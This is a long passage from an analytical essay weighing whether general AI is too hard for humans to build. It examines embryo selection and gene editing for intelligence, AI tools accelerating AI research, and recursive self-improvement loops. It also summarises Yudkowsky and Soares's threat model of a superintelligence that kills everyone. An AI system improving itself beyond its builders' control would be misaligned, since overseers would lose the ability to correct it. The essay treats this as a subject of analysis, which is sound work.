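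Engineers regularly build things that they can't model completely. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that nobody can model exactly how the fundamental forces interact in a steam engine or a computer. They also warn that even an approximate model of a complex system will drift exponentially far from reality. That drift is a serious problem for a forecast that nobody updates, but it matters much less to a driver, who keeps checking the road.

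The book claimed that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately throughout any conversation. This claim, one of the book's more specific ones, now looks weak. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gives such responses, although he thought it didn't understand them. Landgrebe and Smith now accept that language models can model parts of a complex system, such as syntax, but maintain that modelling the whole system remains out of reach. They add that much human skill is unconscious, so training data for it could never exist.

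Landgrebe and Smith's latest statement is close to the barrier claim. They don't think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole, even with optimisation algorithms that humans develop. This covers builders whose only augmentation is software, but they don't explain why it should also hold for people with better brains. Rapaport remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it with much the same brains. An obstacle in the mathematics itself would stop every possible builder, but Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved that one exists. If the obstacle is in the present human mind, augmented humans might overcome it, depending on how far augmentation can raise their ability.

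## How far biological enhancement could raise human ability

Embryo selection is the easiest form of biological enhancement to quantify, and parents can already buy it. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and transferring the one with the best genetic prospects for intelligence to the womb should raise the child's expected ability slightly. Repeating the selection many times, or editing genes directly, could in theory raise it much further.

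### Choosing among embryos

Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and let the embryos grow for several days. A technician removes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A computer then adds up the estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants, which are places where people's DNA differs, to produce a polygenic score. Researchers estimate these effects beforehand by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of adults with their intelligence test results.

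If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over a random choice is

gain = z × r × σ.

Here z is the expected maximum of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. The score's accuracy, r, is its correlation with the true genetic differences in intelligence among the embryos, and σ is the standard deviation of those differences.

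IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, the genetic part has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points. Embryos from one couple have about half the genetic variance of the whole population, so the standard deviation among them is 10.6 × √0.5, or 7.5 points.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, used this figure of 7.5 points and in effect assumed a score that predicts perfectly (r = 1). Their table gives a gain of 4.2 points for the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of 10, 18.8 for the best of 100 and 24.3 for the best of 1,000. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain.

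Real polygenic scores are far from perfect. The most accurate one reported so far comes from Wolfram and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*. They tested it on siblings, including 4,642 pairs in the UK Biobank, a large database of British volunteers. Siblings are the right test because embryos from one couple are siblings too. When one sibling's score was a standard deviation higher than the other's, that sibling's intelligence was about 0.45 standard deviations, or 6.75 IQ points, higher.

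Scores vary about 0.71 times as much among siblings as in the population, so the score predicts a spread of about 4.8 points among the embryos. Dividing by the true spread of 7.5 gives r = 0.64, and the expected gain from 10 embryos is

1.54 × 0.64 × 7.5 ≈ 7.4 IQ points.

The 0.45 includes a correction for poor measurement. The UK Biobank's test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck has a large effect on the results. Without the correction, the figure is 0.355 and the gain is about 5.8 points. Correcting makes sense because parents care about a child's ability, not their score on a short test, but the size of the correction depends on an estimate of the test's reliability.

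A bigger problem is that outsiders can't verify how well the score predicts. Wolfram and colleagues, who work for the embryo-screening company Herasight, withheld the details of their method as a trade secret. One reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the paper for this reason. The journal's editors acknowledged the problem but published the paper.

### Lower estimates

Earlier estimates were much lower. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points. An average gain also doesn't guarantee a gain in every family. The same team used DNA to predict which child would be the tallest in 28 families with many grown-up children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the prediction was right in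 only seven families. In five others, the child with the highest score was shorter than the family's average.

Polygenic scores have improved since 2019, but how much further they can improve is disputed. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis, estimates that selecting among 10 embryos using common variants could add at most 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, puts the maximum at about 6. For comparison, the same person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

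The critic's ceiling of 6 points is not corrected for unreliable tests, so it should be compared with the uncorrected 5.8 from Herasight's score. The company and its critic therefore disagree less than it appears. They differ mainly over the correction and over whether a company could already have reached what the critic considers the theoretical maximum.

Polygenic scores often predict less well within families than among strangers, because a child's genes also indicate what sort of home the child grew up in. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* found that about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families. That half doesn't help in choosing among embryos that would all grow up in the same home. Herasight's score lost only about an eighth of its strength in the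 UK Biobank siblings, an unusually small drop. The score works less well for people without European ancestry, keeping 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% in a small sample of East Asian Americans.

The formula also assumes conditions that few couples meet. Ten healthy embryos is optimistic, and some transfers don't lead to a birth. Parents also have other priorities, and the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly explains in *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* that most of them don't just choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

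No child selected with one of the new scores is old enough to show whether the prediction was right. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says the technology is ready for use against disease, but *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, still calls it experimental, with most of the data coming from models. A gain of 2.5 to 7.4 points may be economically valuable, but it won't take anyone past the most able people alive today.

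### Repeated selection

Selection would be much more powerful if each generation didn't have to grow up first. *Iterated embryo selection*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a way to avoid the wait by repeating the cycle in a laboratory. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Only embryos from the last round would become children. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years, while ten ordinary human generations would take two or three centuries.

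Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of 10 embryos would raise IQ by up to 65 points over five rounds and up to 130 over ten. They expected returns to diminish, since each round uses up some of the variation that selection works on. The genetic score used to choose embryos would also become less accurate. Many of the variants in the score are only markers that usually sit near the variants that affect intelligence. Cells shuffle their DNA when they form eggs and sperm, which separates some markers from those variants. Researchers could retrain the score, but only on existing people, none of whom would yet resemble the tenth-round embryos.

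The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from other cells. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs this way in 2016, and the eggs produced healthy pups. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs, made them discard half of their chromosomes and fertilised them. About 9% developed for six days, but all had chromosomal abnormalities. Katsuhiko Hayashi, who led much of the work on mice, estimated that year that his laboratory was about seven years from producing human eggs and sperm. That may be too optimistic, but a method that works in one mammal will probably work in another eventually.

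### Gene editing and the 100 standard deviations

The largest estimate of how much genetic changes could raise intelligence comes from Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded a company that screens embryos. In a 2015 essay for Nautilus, he wrote that improving every genetic variant that affects cognitive ability would add very roughly 100 standard deviations, which corresponds to an IQ of over 1,000.

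Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each with a better and a worse version, and that a coin toss decides which version of each a person gets. The average person has 5,000 better versions, and the standard deviation is √10,000 / 2 = 50. Somebody with all 10,000 would have 5,000 more than the average, which is 100 standard deviations. Nobody like this has ever lived, because the chance of getting all 10,000 is about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰.

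Hsu's calculation assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Simple addition works well among living people, nearly all of whom are within five or six standard deviations of the average, but that is weak evidence that it would work at fifty. For example, geneticists had found about 12,000 variants that affect height by 2022, and the same arithmetic predicts people eight or nine metres tall, who could hardly stand up. Brains also have physical constraints, including energy, heat and the width of the birth canal.

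Some variants also affect more than one trait, so pushing intelligence to its limit could damage something else. Wolfram and colleagues looked for such harm across 20 psychological traits and found mostly beneficial associations, such as fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder. But they studied ordinary variation, and a variant that is harmless in an ordinary brain could still do harm alongside thousands of other changes. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people.

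These objections don't rule out large gains. Plant breeders in Illinois have selected maize for oil since 1896, and after about 100 generations its oil content had more than quadrupled, far beyond that of any of the original plants. The objections are strong against Hsu's figure of 100 standard deviations but fairly weak against a gain of five, which would still take an average person to a level that only about one in 3.5 million people reaches today.

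If the genetic standard deviation of 10.6 IQ points corresponds to a difference of 50 genetic variants, each variant adds about a fifth of a point, and raising IQ by 15 points takes about 70 edits. Each edit has to change a variant that affects IQ. Selection can rely on a marker near the causal variant, but editing the marker does nothing, and geneticists know the markers much better than the causal variants.

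Hsu expected predictions of intelligence from DNA to improve suddenly once researchers had about a million genomes, which he thought would take roughly a decade. Researchers have since studied more than a million people, but they measured years of schooling, which is a poor substitute for tested ability. Herasight's genetic score explains about 16% of the variance in results on the UK Biobank's test. Hsu's forecast is late, but it has not been refuted, because nobody has combined a million genomes with good intelligence tests.

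Gene editing is at an early stage. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in a single gene, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed to correct one faulty letter of DNA in his liver. That year two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced research on editing embryos, but to prevent inherited disease rather than to raise ability. Going from one edit to 70 without damaging the embryo is a hard engineering problem. Most countries also forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and such a ban would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense.

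### Drugs and implants

Drugs and implants could be used on adults, so nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. The evidence for drugs is discouraging. In a 2023 experiment, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers stimulants and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. The volunteers tried harder but did no better, because the quality of their effort fell.

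Almost everything implants have achieved involves getting information into or out of the brain. Cochlear implants let deaf people hear. An implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink has enabled people with paralysis to move a computer cursor by thinking about it. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis reported that a man who could no longer speak intelligibly could talk through an implant and a computer, which identified about 97% of his words correctly. These devices restore abilities that healthy people already have.

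A faster connection to the brain probably wouldn't help a healthy researcher much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while people think and act at only about 10. The bottleneck is in the brain, so a difficult proof takes hours to understand even though the eyes could take in the pages in minutes.

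Memory implants are the closest thing to an implant for thinking. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the patterns of brain activity that accompanied successful memories in a few epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They then used those patterns to stimulate each patient's hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories, during new memory tasks. Performance improved by about 35%. But epilepsy often harms memory, so the stimulation may have repaired an ability more than extended one. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning.

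### The limits of a biological core

Chalmers expected a ceiling on brains with a biological core for two reasons, slow processing and limits of architecture. The two have different implications for the barrier claim.

Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. No genetic change is likely to close that gap. But slow thinking does little to support the claim that general AI could be too hard for augmented humans to build, because they can take longer, write things down and leave the work to their successors. It would stop them only if one person had to hold the whole project in mind or finish it within a lifetime.

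Limits in the brain's architecture are more serious because extra time may not overcome them, just as a thousand years wouldn't be enough for a dog to learn calculus. If general AI requires some concept that human brains can't form even at their genetic best, a civilisation of enhanced people could work on it forever without success. However, nobody has identified such a concept, and Chalmers doesn't suggest that there is one. He claims that machines will eventually be faster and more intelligent than enhanced brains. If he is right, enhanced people will eventually fall behind machines, but they might still be able to build the first general AI.

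### What more ability buys

Contrary to a common belief, ability does not appear to stop mattering to research above some threshold, so an extra 7 points could help even people who are already very able. The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971. Researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds a mathematics test meant for university applicants and followed those in the top 1% for decades. Even within this group, people with higher scores later earned more doctorates, published more scientific papers and registered more patents. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow found in 2008 that the pattern held among people with the same level of degree.

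But scores leave a great deal unexplained. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman recruited about 1,500 gifted Californian children and excluded many others whose scores were too low, including William Shockley and Luis Alvarez. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, while none of the children Terman chose for their scores won any Nobel Prize. Nobel Prizes are so rare that this could easily be chance. Still, it is a reason not to treat a test result as a measure of what someone will discover.

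These studies also show a correlation, and talented children may have had better schools or more encouragement. Wolfram and colleagues removed much of this problem by comparing siblings in the UK Biobank. They found that a polygenic score one standard deviation higher predicted 0.15 standard deviations more education and 0.16 more occupational status, but they didn't measure scientific output. Choosing the best of 10 embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so the effect on a career would be small but probably real.

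A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If every child in a large population gained 7.4 IQ points, about seven times as many would score above 160, assuming that IQ follows a bell curve and its spread stays the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a hypothetical drug that improves thinking by 1% would hardly be noticeable to one person, but if 10 million scientists took it, the effect might resemble that of hiring 100,000 more.

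Embryo selection on a realistic scale would therefore mainly increase the number of very able people and would barely raise the ability of the most able. This would help if the problem of general AI can be divided among many people. If it depends on an idea that only someone well beyond John von Neumann could have, more people just below his level might never find it, and only repeated selection or extensive gene editing would help.

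In the Nautilus essay, Hsu came close to saying that AI depends on such people. He compared our confidence about AI to that of islanders who find wartime debris on the beach and think they could make aluminium propellers. He thought researchers might stumble on a design they didn't understand, but found it hard to imagine them improving it systematically without deeper comprehension. He proposed a feedback loop in which better minds invent better machine learning, which then helps find the genes for still better minds. In the decade since, researchers have steadily improved neural networks while understanding only a little of what happens inside them, so the need for superhuman designers looks weaker than it did in 2015.

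All the genetic methods involve a long delay. A couple who chose an embryo today would have a child in 2027, and that child would be unlikely to do independent research before about 2052. Repeated selection would first have to be perfected, and would then add years of laboratory work. If enhanced researchers were needed to develop the next round of enhancement, each round would take another 25 years or more. The delay matters to anyone who expects general AI within a few decades, because enhanced humans would arrive too late to contribute to it, but it doesn't affect the barrier claim.

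### Enhancing humans to make AI safe

Some of the strongest advocates of enhancement want it to help make AI safe, not to overcome the difficulty of building general AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI companies are on course to build a superintelligence that kills everyone. They think somebody has to solve the alignment problem first, which is how to make an AI reliably want what its makers intend.

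In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the AI alignment problem doesn't look unsolvable but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it. They worry most that researchers can't tell when they are wrong. Alchemists sincerely believed that they were close to turning lead into gold, and they learned otherwise through centuries of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and expect an idea to work only when it would.

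It isn't clear that intelligence brings this kind of self-knowledge. The psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues have found that people with high test scores are about as likely as others to favour evidence for their own side. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nobody has tested people more intelligent than von Neumann. They are very unsure whether the plan would work and recommend pursuing several others too.

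Under Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, governments would first shut down frontier AI development, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and couldn't win a race against AI companies. They consider enhanced people much safer than AI because such people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, but they admit that a group of geniuses might try to seize power.

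The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came to a similar view after seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that he spent that time trying to find out how to keep AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to do it. He now promotes technology for having healthier and more intelligent children, in the hope that some of them will solve the problem.

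When Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity may face problems that are "legitimately out of reach", they are referring to building a safe superintelligence, which they think is beyond unaided humans. They believe that ordinary people can build a dangerous one by training large networks that nobody understands, and that they will do so soon unless somebody stops them. Their case for enhancement therefore doesn't support the barrier claim, because if they thought general AI was too hard to build, they would have no reason to call for a shutdown.

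## Research by humans with AI tools

Genetic enhancement would take decades to produce its first researcher, but AI developers already augment their abilities every day with AI systems that are not general AIs. These systems write code, search the literature and analyse results, and developers spend some of the time saved on building better systems. The barrier claim therefore has to hold for people with the best software that today's researchers can make, for people with the best software that *those* people can make, and so on.

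### How fast ideas get harder to find

Economists often describe research with a simple equation:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

Growth is the yearly percentage increase in a measure such as the number of transistors on a chip. Research productivity is growth per researcher. If research productivity never changed, a constant number of researchers could sustain the same growth forever.

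*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examined historical data and found research productivity falling almost everywhere. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for crop yields. For the United States economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

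In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. He cites the pharmaceutical industry, which won approval for over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s.

Falling productivity slows research, but it doesn't set a limit by itself. If the eighteenfold rise in the research needed to double chip density was steady between 1971 and 2014, each doubling needed about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose the industry had kept its research staff at its 1971 size, and that only the total person-years of work matter. The first doubling would still have taken two years, the second 2.3 and the third 2.6. Chips as dense as those of 2014 would have arrived after about 236 years, in 2207.

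That is a very long delay, but the constant staff still completes the doubling, and with unlimited time it would complete every later one too. Progress would stop completely only if the next step became infinitely hard or if the total amount of research stopped growing because people, money or time ran out.

In practice, the second condition could be enough for the barrier claim. If each doubling took 14% more work than the last, the 1971 staff would need almost ten million years for a hundred doublings. If general AI were that far away and research effort stopped growing, a civilisation probably wouldn't last long enough to build it. Effort by unaided people also can't grow forever. American research effort has risen by about 4.3% a year, and two more centuries at that rate would multiply it about 5,000-fold. That would take more researchers than there are Americans. Software that does research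 can be copied, so it could keep effort growing after the supply of people runs out.

How discouraging these figures are depends on how we measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the study uses a figure of 25 times as many researchers and points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense over 25 doublings. The latest doubling therefore added about 32 million times as many transistors as the first, or over a million times as many per researcher. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. Nobody knows whether reaching general AI will take something more like a number of doublings or a fixed quantity of discoveries, so we can't infer from the fall in productivity how much research is left.

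### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded the Allen Institute, applied a similar idea to the mind in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called the resulting slowdown the "complexity brake".

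They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by 2045, by which he meant a period of extremely rapid change driven by superhuman AI. He relied heavily on the exponential improvement of computers. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the reply step by step. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating it, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up massively, because neuroscientists have only begun to understand it.

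Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen and Greaves had overestimated how complicated the brain is. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, which he thought would compress to about 50 million because it is so repetitive. He attributed about half of that to the brain, or roughly as much information as a million lines of code. The brain has trillions of connections, but the genome can't specify them one by one, so it must contain rules that repeat the same patterns.

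The genome is good evidence that nobody has to write down trillions of separate facts to specify a brain that can learn. But it is an incomplete specification, since it works only inside a cell, whose chemistry does much of the construction, and the resulting brain then needs years of experience. A short specification can also be very hard to find, just as the proof of a famous theorem may fit in one book but take mathematicians three centuries to discover. Kurzweil's figure therefore limits how much a designer has to specify, but not how much research it takes to find the specification.

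The complexity brake is also an argument about when the singularity will happen. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* presented the dispute that way, and Allen and Greaves did not claim that the singularity would never happen. Supporting the barrier claim would also require evidence that the brake eventually stops research. The declining productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is the same kind of brake, and in every case they studied, researchers kept making progress.

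### Civilisation as the builder

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave a different reason for doubt in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He observed that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed anything more intelligent than itself. He argued that most of what makes people capable lies outside their brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. In his view, if anyone builds a superhuman AI, it will be civilisation as a whole, through the work of countless people over a long time.

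Chollet wanted to show that a single machine slightly better than a human wouldn't suddenly be able to design its own successor, any more than a single very intelligent human can. But his view makes the barrier claim less plausible, because if civilisation is the builder, the limits of an individual brain are a poor guide to what can be built. Someone who couldn't make a pencil after growing up alone in a forest could contribute to a space telescope if they had a library, a laboratory and ten thousand colleagues.

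Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who said in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of people who work together with computers and shared stores of knowledge. One of his examples was Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which then go into computers that take over more of the design work. Intel has improved itself in this way for decades without a runaway acceleration, because large companies also face obstacles that slow them down. Vinding adds that a million times as many programmers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy.

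Intel's history is evidence that a loop in which tools help build better tools need not lead to explosive progress, but it also shows how people get past their own limits. A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many for a team of any size to lay out with pencil and paper. The engineers of the 1970s couldn't have designed one, but they could design chips to run the software that helped design the next ones.

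### Bootstrapping with partial AI

Something similar could happen with AI. Builders who can't make general AI directly may still be able to make a partial AI, such as a good programming assistant. They could use it to make a better assistant, and repeat the process until they can make general AI. They only need to be able to make each system with the help of the previous one.

Chalmers mentions a version of this without people. He notes that self-improvement need not start at the human level, because a system far below that level could reach it if it could design somewhat better systems, which could design better ones in turn. He adds that it isn't obvious that any such system will exist. As a theoretical example he cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", programs that rewrite themselves whenever they can prove the change is an improvement, but nobody had built one. Human builders make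 the idea much easier to believe, because the partial AI can do the parts it is good at and people can do the rest.

The process can still stall in two ways. The next useful tool may be too hard to build with the current ones, or each new tool may add so much less than the last to what researchers can do that their abilities approach a limit. Anyone who accepts that AI tools help but still defends the barrier claim has to believe that one of these will happen before general AI is built.

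Naam argues that the gains shrink. In a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern, he suggests that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

This arithmetic seems wrong. If the team's intelligence is 1 and its AI's is 2, the AI can overcome twice the difficulty that the team could. Under a square law, it can then build a mind √2 times as intelligent as the one the team built, or 2.83, which is 41% *more* intelligent than itself. Naam's 70% would follow if the team could build only a mind equal to its own, but in his example it built one twice as intelligent. The next generations would reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, approaching a limit of 4. Naam's general point still holds, because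 a square law does stop the explosion, though later than he thought.

Naam's example starts with a team that has already built something more intelligent than itself, so it doesn't show that people can't build a general AI. But his square law would also apply to people with tools, so a tool that made builders four times as capable would only double the intelligence of the best machine they could make. If the difficulty grew exponentially, even making them a thousand times as capable would add only a fixed amount to that intelligence. Neither Naam nor anyone else has measured how fast the difficulty grows.

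### The work that AI doesn't do

How much partial AI can speed up research depends on the work it leaves to people. Suppose a project would take 100 years and AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous. The remaining 20% still takes 20 years, so the project goes at most five times as fast. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

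With p = 0.8, a tenfold speed-up of the automated work makes the project about 3.6 times as fast, and no value of s can make it more than 5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about computers with many processors.

The law limits how soon general AI could arrive, but it doesn't determine whether people can build it at all. If people can do the remaining 20% of the work, they will eventually finish the project. They will never finish if even 1% is beyond both them and their tools, however quickly they do the other 99%. The case for the barrier therefore depends less on how much AI can automate than on whether any of the remaining work is impossible for humans.

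*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses what could still limit research done with AI tools. People may still have to supply "taste", the judgement of which research is worth doing. Experiments also need chips, and an AI that writes an experiment in a minute still has to wait for the result. According to an estimate the paper cites, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its products. The rest went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce them.

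One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If every project needed research labour and chips in the same proportions as before, replacing all the researchers with free AI would let the same budget fund only 1.5 times as many projects. That is probably too pessimistic, since better researchers can get more out of the same chips by choosing more informative experiments. But economists who tried to measure how far research labour can replace experimental computing reached no clear conclusion.

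The same arithmetic applies within AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that runs two algorithms, each using half of the total compute. If AI keeps improving only one of them, the total can fall by at most half. Progress would be fast at first and then stall until somebody improved the other algorithm. Some parts are also near a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

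Computing power could impose a stricter limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until developers get more chips. Real progress in algorithms does seem to have helped large training runs much more than small ones. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could be a result of what researchers were looking for. They had more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best on few.

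If the first explanation is right, a world that stopped building chips would eventually stop improving its AI too, possibly before reaching general AI. The world's AI computing capacity is growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. That growth can't last, but the barrier claim requires it to end permanently before there is enough capacity to build general AI.

### How much AI speeds up research today

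The contribution of AI tools is hard to measure because people are bad at judging it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on this in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them 20% faster.

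METR repeated the experiment with later AI tools, and the results suggested a speedup instead of a slowdown. Programmers who returned from the first experiment took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were also compatible with no effect. By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. The experiment therefore left out work on which AI might have helped a great deal, and METR considered the results unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved.

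More recent figures are much higher, but they are self-reported. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In a survey that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, the company's staff put their own productivity gain at about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. The programmers in the METR experiment got even the direction of the effect wrong, which is a good reason to agree.

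Records of people's actual work avoid that problem but have others. Anthropic reports that the amount of code its engineers add per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. However, AI tends to write long programs, so an eightfold rise in code doesn't mean an eightfold rise in progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is evidence that its researchers find the tools worth the computing power they use, but it doesn't measure research results, and the share may have started very small.

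Programming is only part of research. Anthropic compared decisions about AI research made by Claude models with those made by its own researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If the comparison is fair, it matters more for bootstrapping than the amount of code does, because choosing what to try next is the part of the job that people expected to keep longest. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and choosing well between given options is easier than coming up with them.

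Results on complete pieces of research are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, but usually fail at complex debugging. Chenglei Si and colleagues asked over 100 language-technology researchers to propose or review research ideas, and the reviewers rated AI-generated ideas more highly than those of human experts. When the team later had experts carry out some of the ideas, scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the humans'. In work published in 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI attempt four research projects by itself and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

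The evidence makes it likely that AI now speeds up at least the programming in AI research, perhaps substantially. It's much less clear how much faster AI itself is improving as a result.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine figures of this kind to estimate how strong the loop is. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. In their model, it would if

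(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Past models suggest that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, so the third term is 6.5. The second term must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point has to make research about 15% more productive. That makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point, and the cycle repeats.

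To estimate the actual effect, they compare two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made programmers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about elevenfold. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, the figure would be about 4%.

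Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger. They stress that the calculation is rough, and it depends heavily on the return to research. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite an estimate of ten times. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research would rise to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But by Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain in programming is a much smaller gain in research as a whole.

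People can still build a general AI without a self-sustaining loop. At 9% per point, each point gained leads to about 0.56 of a point more through better research, which leads to about 0.32 more, and so on. In this model, even this weak loop multiplies the growth from additional people and chips by about 2.3, but the builders have to keep adding them.

The more serious difficulty is that AI might keep improving at the wrong things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI improves most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code faster. It could become superhuman at those tasks and speed up its own progress on benchmarks, while improving little at tasks that are harder to check. It might also remain poor at making major breakthroughs, such as finding a way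 for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings.

In his version of the intelligence explosion, Chalmers separates the capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, from the capacities we care about, such as scientific reasoning. An explosion in the first brings about an explosion in the others only if they are correlated, so that a large enough gain in programming ability always produces some gain in scientific reasoning. He considers such correlations plausible for some capacities but says that whether each one holds is a substantive question.

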